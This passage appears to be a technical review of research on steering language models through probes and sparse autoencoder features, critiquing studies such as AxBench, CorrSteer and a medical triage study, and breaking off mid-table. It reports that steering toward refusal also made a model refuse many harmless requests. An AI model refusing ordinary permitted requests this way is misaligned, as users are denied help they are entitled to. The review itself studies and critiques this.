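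These figures partly restate the formula, since the product of the factors is by definition the effect of a small push. The experiment also shows that real pushes behave roughly as the formula predicts, and that each factor varies enough in ordinary text to make an intervention fail. The most informative result is the reversal, which implies that a direction computed from examples of a concept often points away from the concept's words in ordinary passages.

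The 95% figure also depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In the film example, the same push raises "great" from 20% to 30% in one case and from 1% to 1.6% in the other. The second gain is much smaller in points but slightly larger in proportion, so a measure based on ratios would not show a loss.

A further experiment by Shafran and Geva avoids some of this circularity by using a language model to score whole texts for the concept and for fluency. At each generation step, they calculated the product of the factors for every earlier position and steered only at the best quarter of those positions. This raised the combined score by an average of 44% over steering at the same number of random positions, and it helped in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. Steering at the worst quarter lowered the score by 15.5%. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs new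 gradients for every generated token.

### Causal probes

A probe may rely on directions that help classification but hardly affect the model's output. Shafran and Geva removed these by averaging the matrix $G$ over the training examples for a concept and keeping the 128 directions with the largest effect on the next few tokens. They then trained an ordinary logistic probe on only those directions and called it a causal probe.

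Median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Almost all of the improvement came from the concept appearing more clearly, not from the text being more fluent. The steering strength was chosen on some prompts and the score measured on others, so the winner's curse should not explain the gains.

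Causal probes often performed about as well as the difference in means, which is much simpler to compute. Their success is therefore stronger evidence about what is wrong with ordinary probe weights than about the best way to steer. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using gradients. Restricting a probe to any 128 directions limits how much noise it can cancel, and Shafran and Geva did not compare their probes with ones restricted to, say, the 128 directions of greatest variance.

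Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied the amount of noise cancelling directly. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference in means and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations within each class. They tested the directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

for many values of $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that adjusts strongly for noise, as a probe's weights do, and a large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was not the best one for detection and lay closer to the difference in means. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

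For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to test detection and steering matched.

### The same feature, different effects

Shafran and Geva's factors describe a push towards a known list of words. Hoang and colleagues asked the more open question of whether removing an SAE feature changes the output the same way every time. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in all the logits. They call this set of changes the feature's effect cloud.

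To see whether the changes $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ point the same way, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

If every removal has the same effect apart from its size, $C$ is 1. If half the removals change "apple" and the other half change "car", and these effects are perpendicular, $C$ is close to 0.5. The researchers also tested for more complicated patterns, such as effects that fall into a few groups or stay within a small subspace.

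Some of the features came from tasks in which the model had to copy words, translate them or apply rules given in the prompt. Removing these features together had damaged performance, but their individual effects rarely had a consistent direction. Of 239 selections across four tasks and three SAEs, three had effects in a single direction, three had effects within a small subspace, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of these patterns. A feature that supports copying has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a vector that always promotes the same word could not replace it.

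Other features helped the model recall which country a city is in. Only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects in a single consistent direction, though one would expect a feature for France to have a steadier effect. Between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure. An automated search had chosen the features by intervening on them, so selecting features by their causal effects did not ensure that those effects were uniform.

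The lack of a common direction is weaker evidence against steering than these counts suggest. Suppose 30% of each effect's length lies along a shared direction that changes the logit of "France", and the rest is different every time. The average cosine would be only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, yet every removal would affect "France" in the same way, so the feature would control that word but have unpredictable side effects. The measure also gives every token equal weight, so changes among thousands of words the model would never write can hide a consistent effect on the few it might write. The experiment covers one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

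### Disruption without control

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used the same matrix $G$ to predict how much an ablation disturbs the output. If removing a feature changes the activation by $\Delta h$, the predicted disturbance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h.$$

For a push $v$, half the square of the capacity estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

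Picozzi tested the prediction on 303 ablations of 57 SAE features at one layer of Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the measured disturbance was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength, a difference of 0.101 (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.136). A very high correlation is expected, since the formula is the leading term of the quantity it predicts. The result shows that removing one feature was a small enough change for the approximation to hold. Activation strength was already a good guide, but it doesn't account for the output being more sensitive to some directions than to others.

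Neither measure indicates whether the disturbance helps the concept. In the film table, three of the pushes have the same capacity (0.32) and therefore the same predicted disturbance (0.05 nats). One raises the probability of "great" by 10 points, one lowers it by 10 points, and one only moves probability from "terrible" to "long".

Picozzi's other measurements on the same ablations confirm the difference. Picozzi predicted the share of the total change in probability that fell on a chosen set of tokens by dividing the squared first-order effect on those tokens by the predicted disturbance. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the measured share, compared with 0.506 for an ordinary attribution. The attribution was much better at predicting the size of the effect on the chosen tokens, with a correlation of 0.987 compared with 0.525 for the ratio. Dividing by the disturbance cancels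 the capacity, so the ratio can identify a precise intervention but can't be used to judge whether it is strong enough to be useful.

Steering can affect the output efficiently and still favour the right answer only because it promotes that answer's letter, not the judgement the letter stands for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C. They computed difference-in-means directions between these judgements, then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's log-probability by 4.63 relative to the answer it was meant to replace. Under one new assignment, steering still raised the target's old letter by 3.00 relative to the other answer's old letter, but it moved the judgement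 itself 0.33 away from the target.

Most of this effect came from the part of the direction that lay along the gradients of the letters' logits. This part had only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but, when isolated, kept 96.3% of the effect on the letters. On another dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem depends on the task. But in the first experiment, a method that selects directions for their effect on a list of tokens would favour the letter-changing part, and it would look successful until someone changed the labels.

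### Strong pushes and concepts without word lists

Like attributions, all of these measures are reliable only for small changes. If the push in the film example were ten times as strong, the formula would give a 100-point increase in the probability of "great", to an impossible 120%. The exact softmax gives 98%, and in a real model the later layers would also respond differently.

Shafran and Geva found that the predicted and measured KL divergence agreed closely over a wide range of strengths, but they tested this with random directions, which mostly have little effect. Picozzi measured how the approximation worsens as interventions get larger. Both Picozzi and *FishBack* (2026) use the geometry of the output to find steering directions that disturb the output less. Picozzi predicted by what factor such a direction would reduce disruption compared with the plain gradient, for the same change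 in the target. Across 11 models, the measured factor averaged 92% of the predicted one for the smallest interventions and 76% for interventions ten times as large.

None of these studies examined a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether sensitivity is as concentrated in the largest models.

The reliance on word lists is harder to fix with more experiments. A list works reasonably well for refusal or the names of countries. No such list exists for honesty, because "Paris" is an honest answer to one question and a lie to another. Calculating responsiveness or alignment for honesty would require a different list for every prompt, and someone who already knows the true answer to write it.

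## Ranking features by what activates them or by what they do

Most researchers choose SAE features for steering by looking at the texts that activate each one, but they could also intervene on each feature and measure how the output changes. Choosing features by intervention has usually yielded ones with larger effects, though the improvement is smaller than some papers report. In one recent study, features matched to labelled texts steered well with little help from interventions.

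### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that tests detection and steering on the same concepts. They took the concepts from a public list of descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, each method has to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, some of which use a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

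$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of how steered outputs are scored. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

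The table shows average results for some of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature with the best AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |

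The last two rows compare two ways of choosing an SAE feature for a concept. One is to use the feature whose description originally supplied the concept. The other is to search all the features for the one that best separates labelled training texts. Searching greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. In direct steering comparisons on each concept, the features found by searching beat the original ones 48.8% of the time, counting ties as half.

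As in the earlier experiments on truthfulness, the difference in means steered much better than the linear probe, although the two were about equally good at detection.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAEs' poor results on the feature descriptions, which a language model wrote. These often name single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Many are probably poor descriptions even of what activates the feature, given the AUROC of 0.695. But bad descriptions cannot fully explain the results, because features that matched the concepts much better did not steer any better.

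### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many SAE features mainly respond to what is in the input and have little effect on what the model writes. To distinguish these from features that do affect the output, they first apply the logit lens to each feature, treating its decoder direction as if it were the residual stream after the last layer, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

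The input score measures whether these words also activate the feature. If $T$ is the set of tokens that activate it most strongly in a sample of sentences, and $L$ is the word list, then

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}.$$

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the experimenter strongly amplifies the feature, by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest next token on the list, $r$ its rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change that the amplification causes in

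$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

The rank hardly matters in practice. A token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, so with Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore almost equal to the increase in probability of the most likely word on the list.

One feature at layer 8, whose list consists of forms of "primary", has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it after "She saw a", small and medium pushes did not produce the concept, and a large one made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22, whose list consists of forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. A moderate push produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and a larger one produced "hair" repeatedly.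 The feature's input score is probably zero because it activates on words that come before "hair" rather than on "hair" itself.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, this was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Because the two scores peak at different depths, pooling the layers would produce much of this pattern even if the scores were unrelated within each layer.

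Features with high input and output scores can still steer the model in an unexpected way. One such feature, with an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, has a word list that starts with "contact". Amplifying it made the model write about "lenses", a word further down the list that often follows "contact".

The input score does not measure how well a feature detects a concept. A feature that activates whenever a text is about to mention hair could be an excellent detector and still score zero. A low output score also does not mean that a feature has no effect. Amplifying the "primary" feature had a clear effect, but it produced the word "school", and the score only counts words on the feature's own list. The rarity of features with high input and output scores is therefore weak evidence that good detectors steer badly.

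### How much the output score helps

Arad and colleagues tested whether output scores predict steering by counting how many listed words appeared in short continuations of 50 sentence openings. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of this gain came from layer depth, since features in the later layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering. Removing the same number of features at random did not raise the average.

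This test uses the same word list for the score and the outcome. It shows that a feature that strongly promotes its words after one prompt also tends to promote them after others, and at strengths that keep the text readable. It can't show whether those words express the concept a user has in mind.

A second test avoids this problem by using the concepts and rating scales from AxBench, so a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept. The table gives the steering scores for Gemma-2-9B.

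| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the bottom row with the top one. Filtering raised the score above their own unfiltered result by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Most of the total increase at layer 31 came before filtering.

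Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than Wu and colleagues' because they used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also used a different model as the judge. The order of averaging may be another reason, since averaging the ratings first can never produce a lower score. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each text's ratings and then average over texts, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's texts and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose two texts are rated for concept, instruction and fluency, and one gets 2, 0 and 2 while the other gets 0, 2 and 2. Each text has a harmonic mean of 0, so the first method gives 0. The second method averages the ratings to 1, 1 and 2, which gives 1.2.

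The filter also removes concepts. Each concept in this dataset belongs to one feature, so rejecting a feature drops its concept from the average instead of leading to a better feature for it. The score of 0.546 therefore covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while LoRA (a lightweight form of fine-tuning) scored 0.602 on all the concepts, so comparing the two favors the SAE. The experiment also doesn't test whether the output score can pick the best of several candidate features for a given concept, which is what a user needs to know.

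The filter also helped in a later study that kept everything else the same. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained their own SAEs for three models and measured steering with and without the filter. The average score rose by 71% to 80%, from 0.133 to 0.233 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.255 in Gemma-2-9B. The filtered average again covers fewer features.

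### Matching features to the tags on forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen had more success selecting features by correlation. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums that users had labeled with tags such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1, which combines the proportion of predictions that are correct with the proportion of tagged posts that are correctly identified. Their version adjusts for how common each tag is and penalizes false positives heavily.

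Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001, then took the 50 pairs with the highest scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which surprised them.

Some of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also did better on the forum tags than on the old descriptions, and the LoRA figure comes from the original concepts. Keeping only the 50 best matches also drops every tag that no feature matches well. Interventions also influenced the rule indirectly, because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned its settings on steering results from one layer and seven of the forums. They held out a second layer and the other four forums.

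Even so, the result needs explaining, because choosing features by AUROC had not helped in the original benchmark. That search had to pick a feature for every concept, even when the best match was poor. It also judged a feature by its highest activation in a text, so one active token was enough, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for activity across a share of the post. A feature that stays active throughout a passage about baseball may well help the model predict more words about baseball, so for topics like this, a feature that detects the topic could easily control it too.

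The method did not carry over to every model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with features from another collection of SAEs.

### Gradients against probes in four models

Guo and colleagues proved that records of ordinary runs cannot in general determine an intervention's effect. They also measured how far the two diverge in practice, using GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each, on eleven tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations within each task. One of their selection methods, FDFI, ranks features by how much they help predict this output, while accounting for overlap between features.

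In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating its top-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating its 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although the first edit was four times as large. The gradient predicted both changes well. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to perform better, so it only illustrates what can happen.

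The overall results are stronger evidence. The attributions of FDFI's features were typically only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as their slopes, and noise in the probe's slopes does not explain the gap. In simulations where the true slope equalled the attribution, the median ratio was typically between 7% and 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a ratio as low as the real one. The team also steered in small steps with features selected for their large slopes. The slopes were about 130 to 400 times the measured effects, while the attributions matched those effects almost exactly.

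When the team ablated features one at a time, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance only because the team counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and a probe on the last token predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there. Probes that averaged over all positions rarely predicted no change, but they still disagreed with the attribution about the direction in 16% to 54% of cases.

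The team then compared ways of choosing a set of up to ten features. They ablated each set on prompts not used to calculate the attributions and measured the absolute size of the average effect. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the difference in class means in 24 combinations, and than FDFI's sets in 23. In Gemma-2-2B, however, FDFI's sets had a larger effect on average, by 0.209 standard deviations. Across the four models, the team could not distinguish attribution from FDFI once they allowed for variation between tasks.

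Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because the team chose the attribution sets to maximise a first-order estimate of the quantity they then measured. The measure also ignores the direction of the effect. In the Turkish example, ablating the more influential feature made the right answer more likely, which would work against someone trying to suppress that answer. Someone with such a goal would have to rank features by the sign of the attribution as well as its size.

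Summing the predictions for single features does not always predict the effect of ablating them together, either. When the model completed "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

Attribution became less useful as steering got stronger. For each combination of model and task, the team checked whether each ranking put the feature with the largest steering effect first. The table shows how many times out of 28 each ranking did. Random guessing would succeed about three times.

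| Steering strength | Attribution | Probe slope | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's score | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| The feature's highest activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Twice the highest activation | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Five times the highest activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At the largest strength, no ranking was much better than guessing. The output score measures the effect of a very strong push, but on only one prompt.

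### Are features that people can understand better for steering?

Researchers often prefer features whose activity is easy to describe. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs across five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. They measured steering with the scoring method from AxBench.

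The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it worked for steering was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.543, and disappeared among the least sparse.

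The study compared averages for whole SAEs, so its results don't show whether the most understandable feature within an SAE is a good choice. Two features in the same SAE could differ far more than two SAEs do.

Wang and colleagues also proposed their own selection rule. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens rises or falls, regardless of which tokens those are. Features with large changes steered better than those selected by output score, with steering scores of 0.328 against 0.233 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.399 against 0.292 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.289 against 0.255 in Gemma-2-9B. The average gain is about 30%, although Wang and colleagues report 52.52%. The gain is probably inflated because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

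The paper also concludes that interpretability becomes irrelevant among the features that steer well. Its evidence is a correlation of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But percentage gain depends on the starting score. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.35 gains only 75% but ends with a higher score. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, which by itself would lower the correlation. Comparing interpretability with the final scores would have been a better test.

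### When the intervention changes

A selection rule that works for one kind of intervention may not work for another. In their earlier work on truthfulness, Li and colleagues chose the attention heads whose probes were most accurate, then shifted those heads' activations along a difference in means. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated this on 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads and found that the heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than random ones.

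They then trained the edits directly to make the model prefer truthful answers. Training on random heads often worked as well as training on the selected ones, and nearly as well as training on all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Probe accuracy was therefore of little use for deciding where to train an edit. It had helped to find heads where a difference in means would work, possibly because that direction is very noisy in heads with inaccurate probes.

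Choosing a location by intervention instead of by probe does not solve this problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied two methods that researchers had used together, one for finding where a model stores a fact and one for changing it. The first, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers to measure how much of the probability returns. The second, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a different answer.

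For 652 facts in GPT-J, edits at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, did not work better on the facts that tracing located there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, whereas it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

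The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar when Hase and colleagues used other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others.

They then made the editing task more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to recover the correct answer from a prompt with the same kind of noise. Tracing now explained at most an additional 3% of the variation in editing success. Restoring an activation and rewriting a weight are both causal tests, but where one worked barely predicted where the other would. The feature with the largest ablation effect may therefore not be the best one to steer with.

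## Correlational selection tried on practical tasks

Two studies from 2026 chose SAE features by correlation to improve a model's performance on a practical task. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B refuses from 46.6% to 73.8%, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, clamping hazard-related features corrected no missed hazards, but the intervention may have had no effect on the model at all. The contrast between these results is therefore weaker evidence about correlation than it first seems.

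### Steering with features that accompany success

Cho and colleagues let a model answer training questions and recorded the activity of every SAE feature while it wrote. Let $z_i$ be the highest activity of feature $i$ over the tokens of an answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct (or, for a harmful request, if the model refuses) and 0 otherwise. They ranked the features by the correlation

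$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

and took the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. To steer with a feature, they added $c_i d_i$ to the residual stream from the last token of the prompt onwards, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction and $c_i$ is the average of $z_i$ over the correct answers. A second version of the method prunes this set. It amplifies each feature alone on validation questions and keeps the feature only if the score rises.

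The table gives scores for Gemma-2 2B in percent, with the standard deviation across five runs (three for the maths problems).

| Task | No steering | One feature per layer | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 |
| Exam questions with four options (MMLU) | 52.2 ± 0.0 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 1.2 |
| Exam questions with ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 30.4 ± 0.2 | 30.9 ± 0.2 | 30.6 ± 0.1 |
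| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 | 3.8 ± 0.1 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 54.4 ± 0.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 ± 0.7 |

Most of the gain on MMLU may come from better formatting. Gemma sometimes answered with something other than A, B, C or D, and forcing it to choose one of those letters raised its score to 55.39% without steering. Steering averaged 55.48%. Cho and colleagues conclude that steering does more than fix the format, but they base this on a single run that reached 56.32%. They also removed every feature whose description mentioned formatting or code and kept 89% of the gain, but the resulting score of 55.12% is slightly below what forcing a letter achieves. A feature described as medical could still make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

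The increase in refusals is larger, but it extends to harmless requests. In a separate test of steering strength, the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points, from 46.4% to 60.4%, and refusals of harmless requests by 19.5 points, from 2.4% to 21.9%. The paper describes this as a targeted improvement in safety, but a model that had become more inclined to refuse requests in general would produce similar numbers.

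On the maths problems, the runs behind the average differed widely. Three runs would have exactly this mean and spread if two stayed at 54.4% and one fell to 12.1%, so steering may have had no effect in most runs and greatly lowered the score in one. Cho and colleagues suggest that a multi-step solution needs different steering at different steps, which a fixed push cannot provide. Steering may not be the only problem, since fine-tuning the model also lowered its score, to 47.0%.

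Refusals suit this method because they are worded alike. The selected features had correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 with refusal, compared with 0.17 to 0.35 for correct maths answers. Since the method measures activity while the model writes, some of the refusal features probably respond to phrases such as "I cannot". Amplifying a feature that is active during such text makes the model more likely to produce it. A maths solution has no comparable wording that would make it correct.

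Features that correlate with wrong answers did not help with steering. Subtracting the most negatively correlated feature changed scores very little. Subtracting one such feature at every layer cut accuracy from 75.4% to 12.2% on social-bias questions whose answers are in the text. If correlation were a reliable guide to control, removing features that accompany failure should have helped. However, subtracting a fixed amount from features that are often inactive also produces activations that would never occur naturally.

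### Controls that broke the model

To check that the correlations mattered, Cho and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU with shuffled labels, and again with randomly chosen features. Accuracy fell from 52.2% without steering to 6.2% and 6.3%. When they forced the model to choose a letter, it scored 28.6% and 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

These results show that some pushes are very harmful and that the selected features avoid this harm. The paper doesn't give the size of the random pushes, so the results don't show that the selected features help more than random pushes of the same size. Most SAE features are inactive on most prompts, so the method's rule would give a typical random feature a coefficient near zero, and steering with it should have left accuracy close to 52%. The collapse suggests that the random pushes were larger than the rule would make them, or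 that the random choice included some very active features.

The result with shuffled labels is also odd. With 4,000 examples and 16,384 features per layer, chance should produce a top correlation of about 0.06 in every layer. The paper reports 0.038 in one layer and zero in the others, where it says no feature passed a threshold. But the published selection rule has no threshold other than zero. If only one layer supplied a feature, that feature reduced accuracy from 52% to 6%, which would be a remarkable effect for a push of natural size.

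### How many correlated features pass an intervention test

The pruning step shows how many features chosen by correlation also help when amplified, a count that is rarely reported. The following results are for Llama-3.1 8B, where steering started with one feature in each of 31 layers.

| Task | Features kept | No steering | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27 | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| MMLU | 24 | 61.4% | 61.7% |
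| Social bias, answer in the text | 17 | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Social bias, answer not in the text | 14 | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 32.1% | 35.1% |

In total, 87 of 155 features (56%) passed. A feature that changed some answers at random would pass slightly less than half the time, because a tie counts as a failure. The differences between tasks are too large to come from independent coin tosses, but the features for each task share the same validation questions, so their scores can rise and fall together.

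The number of features kept is also a poor guide to the benefit. On MMLU, pruning left 24 features, which corrected 286 answers and spoiled 249. If steering had no real effect, the difference would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{286 + 249} \approx 23$, so a difference of 37 could easily be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, pruning left five features, which corrected 103 answers and spoiled 40, a difference of more than five standard deviations.

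The HarmBench figure is the least reliable. Cho and colleagues used 70% of the HarmBench prompts, or 280, for testing. They used 27% for selection and 3% for validation, which works out to 108 and 12 prompts. Llama refused only two of the 280 test prompts without steering, so it probably refused none of the 12 validation prompts. If so, a feature could pass by producing a single refusal, and it could not reduce the number of refusals. A feature that raised the refusal rate to 5% would pass 46% of the time.

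The selection relied on very few refusals. At Llama's normal refusal rate, 108 prompts would contain fewer than one refusal on average, so the correlations may describe one or two unusual answers. When used alone, the feature with the highest correlation produced one refusal on the 280 test prompts, fewer than with no steering. The complete set of 31 features raised refusals to 17.9%, so the method did find something useful, but pruning the set lowered this to 15.7%. The paper also reports that steering with the pruned set removed seven refusals, which conflicts with its scores because the unsteered model had made only two.

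These pass rates therefore aren't a usable estimate of how often a correlated feature controls a behaviour. The earlier removal experiment on Pythia is better evidence because 45% of features passed, compared with only 0.5% of matched controls.

### A clamp that changed nothing

Basu and colleagues clamped the 20 hazard features at their typical level and at twice that level, and neither setting changed any of the model's 144 verdicts on hazardous cases. They suggest that later layers compensated for the clamping.

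The model is unlikely to have compensated completely in every case, since studies have mostly found self-repair to be partial and to vary between prompts. Basu and colleagues did not test for compensation. The model's answers could be up to 300 tokens long, and a change to one early token can alter everything that follows, so an intervention that reached the output should have changed a few verdicts by accident. Elsewhere in the study, weak pushes in a random direction coincided with changes to 14 of the 144 verdicts.

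The clamp therefore probably had no effect. This SAE was hardly sparse, so setting 20 of its many active features to typical values may have barely changed the activation. A bug in the code would produce the same result. The random-feature control cannot distinguish useless features from an intervention that doesn't work. A positive control, such as clamping a feature known to change the output, could have distinguished them.

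It is also unclear that the features tracked hazards. Half of the 400 cases were test cases written by a physician and half were real patient messages, but 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician and only 68 of the 256 harmless cases did. Consider a classifier that only recognises the source and calls every physician-written case hazardous. For a yes-or-no classifier like this, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it flags and the share of harmless cases it leaves alone:

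$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) = \frac{0.917 + 0.734}{2} \approx 0.83$$

The probe's 0.982 is well above this, so it must have used other information too. But a probe at layer 0, where activations mostly reflect individual words, reached 0.964. Much of the "knowledge" in the paper's gap between knowledge and action could therefore be vocabulary and style. Features that only distinguish a physician's writing from real messages would also pass the study's significance test.

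The number of missed hazards is also uncertain. The study searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105. Many of the 79 supposed misses were therefore probably correct answers worded differently, and steering could have "corrected" them by changing the wording.

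### The other three methods

Basu and colleagues also adjusted named concepts in a medical model and added steering vectors to Qwen at two layers. The next table gives the results. The net gain is the number of misses corrected minus the number of correct detections spoiled, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Intervention | Strength | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Net gain, random control |
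|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | – | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | −3 |
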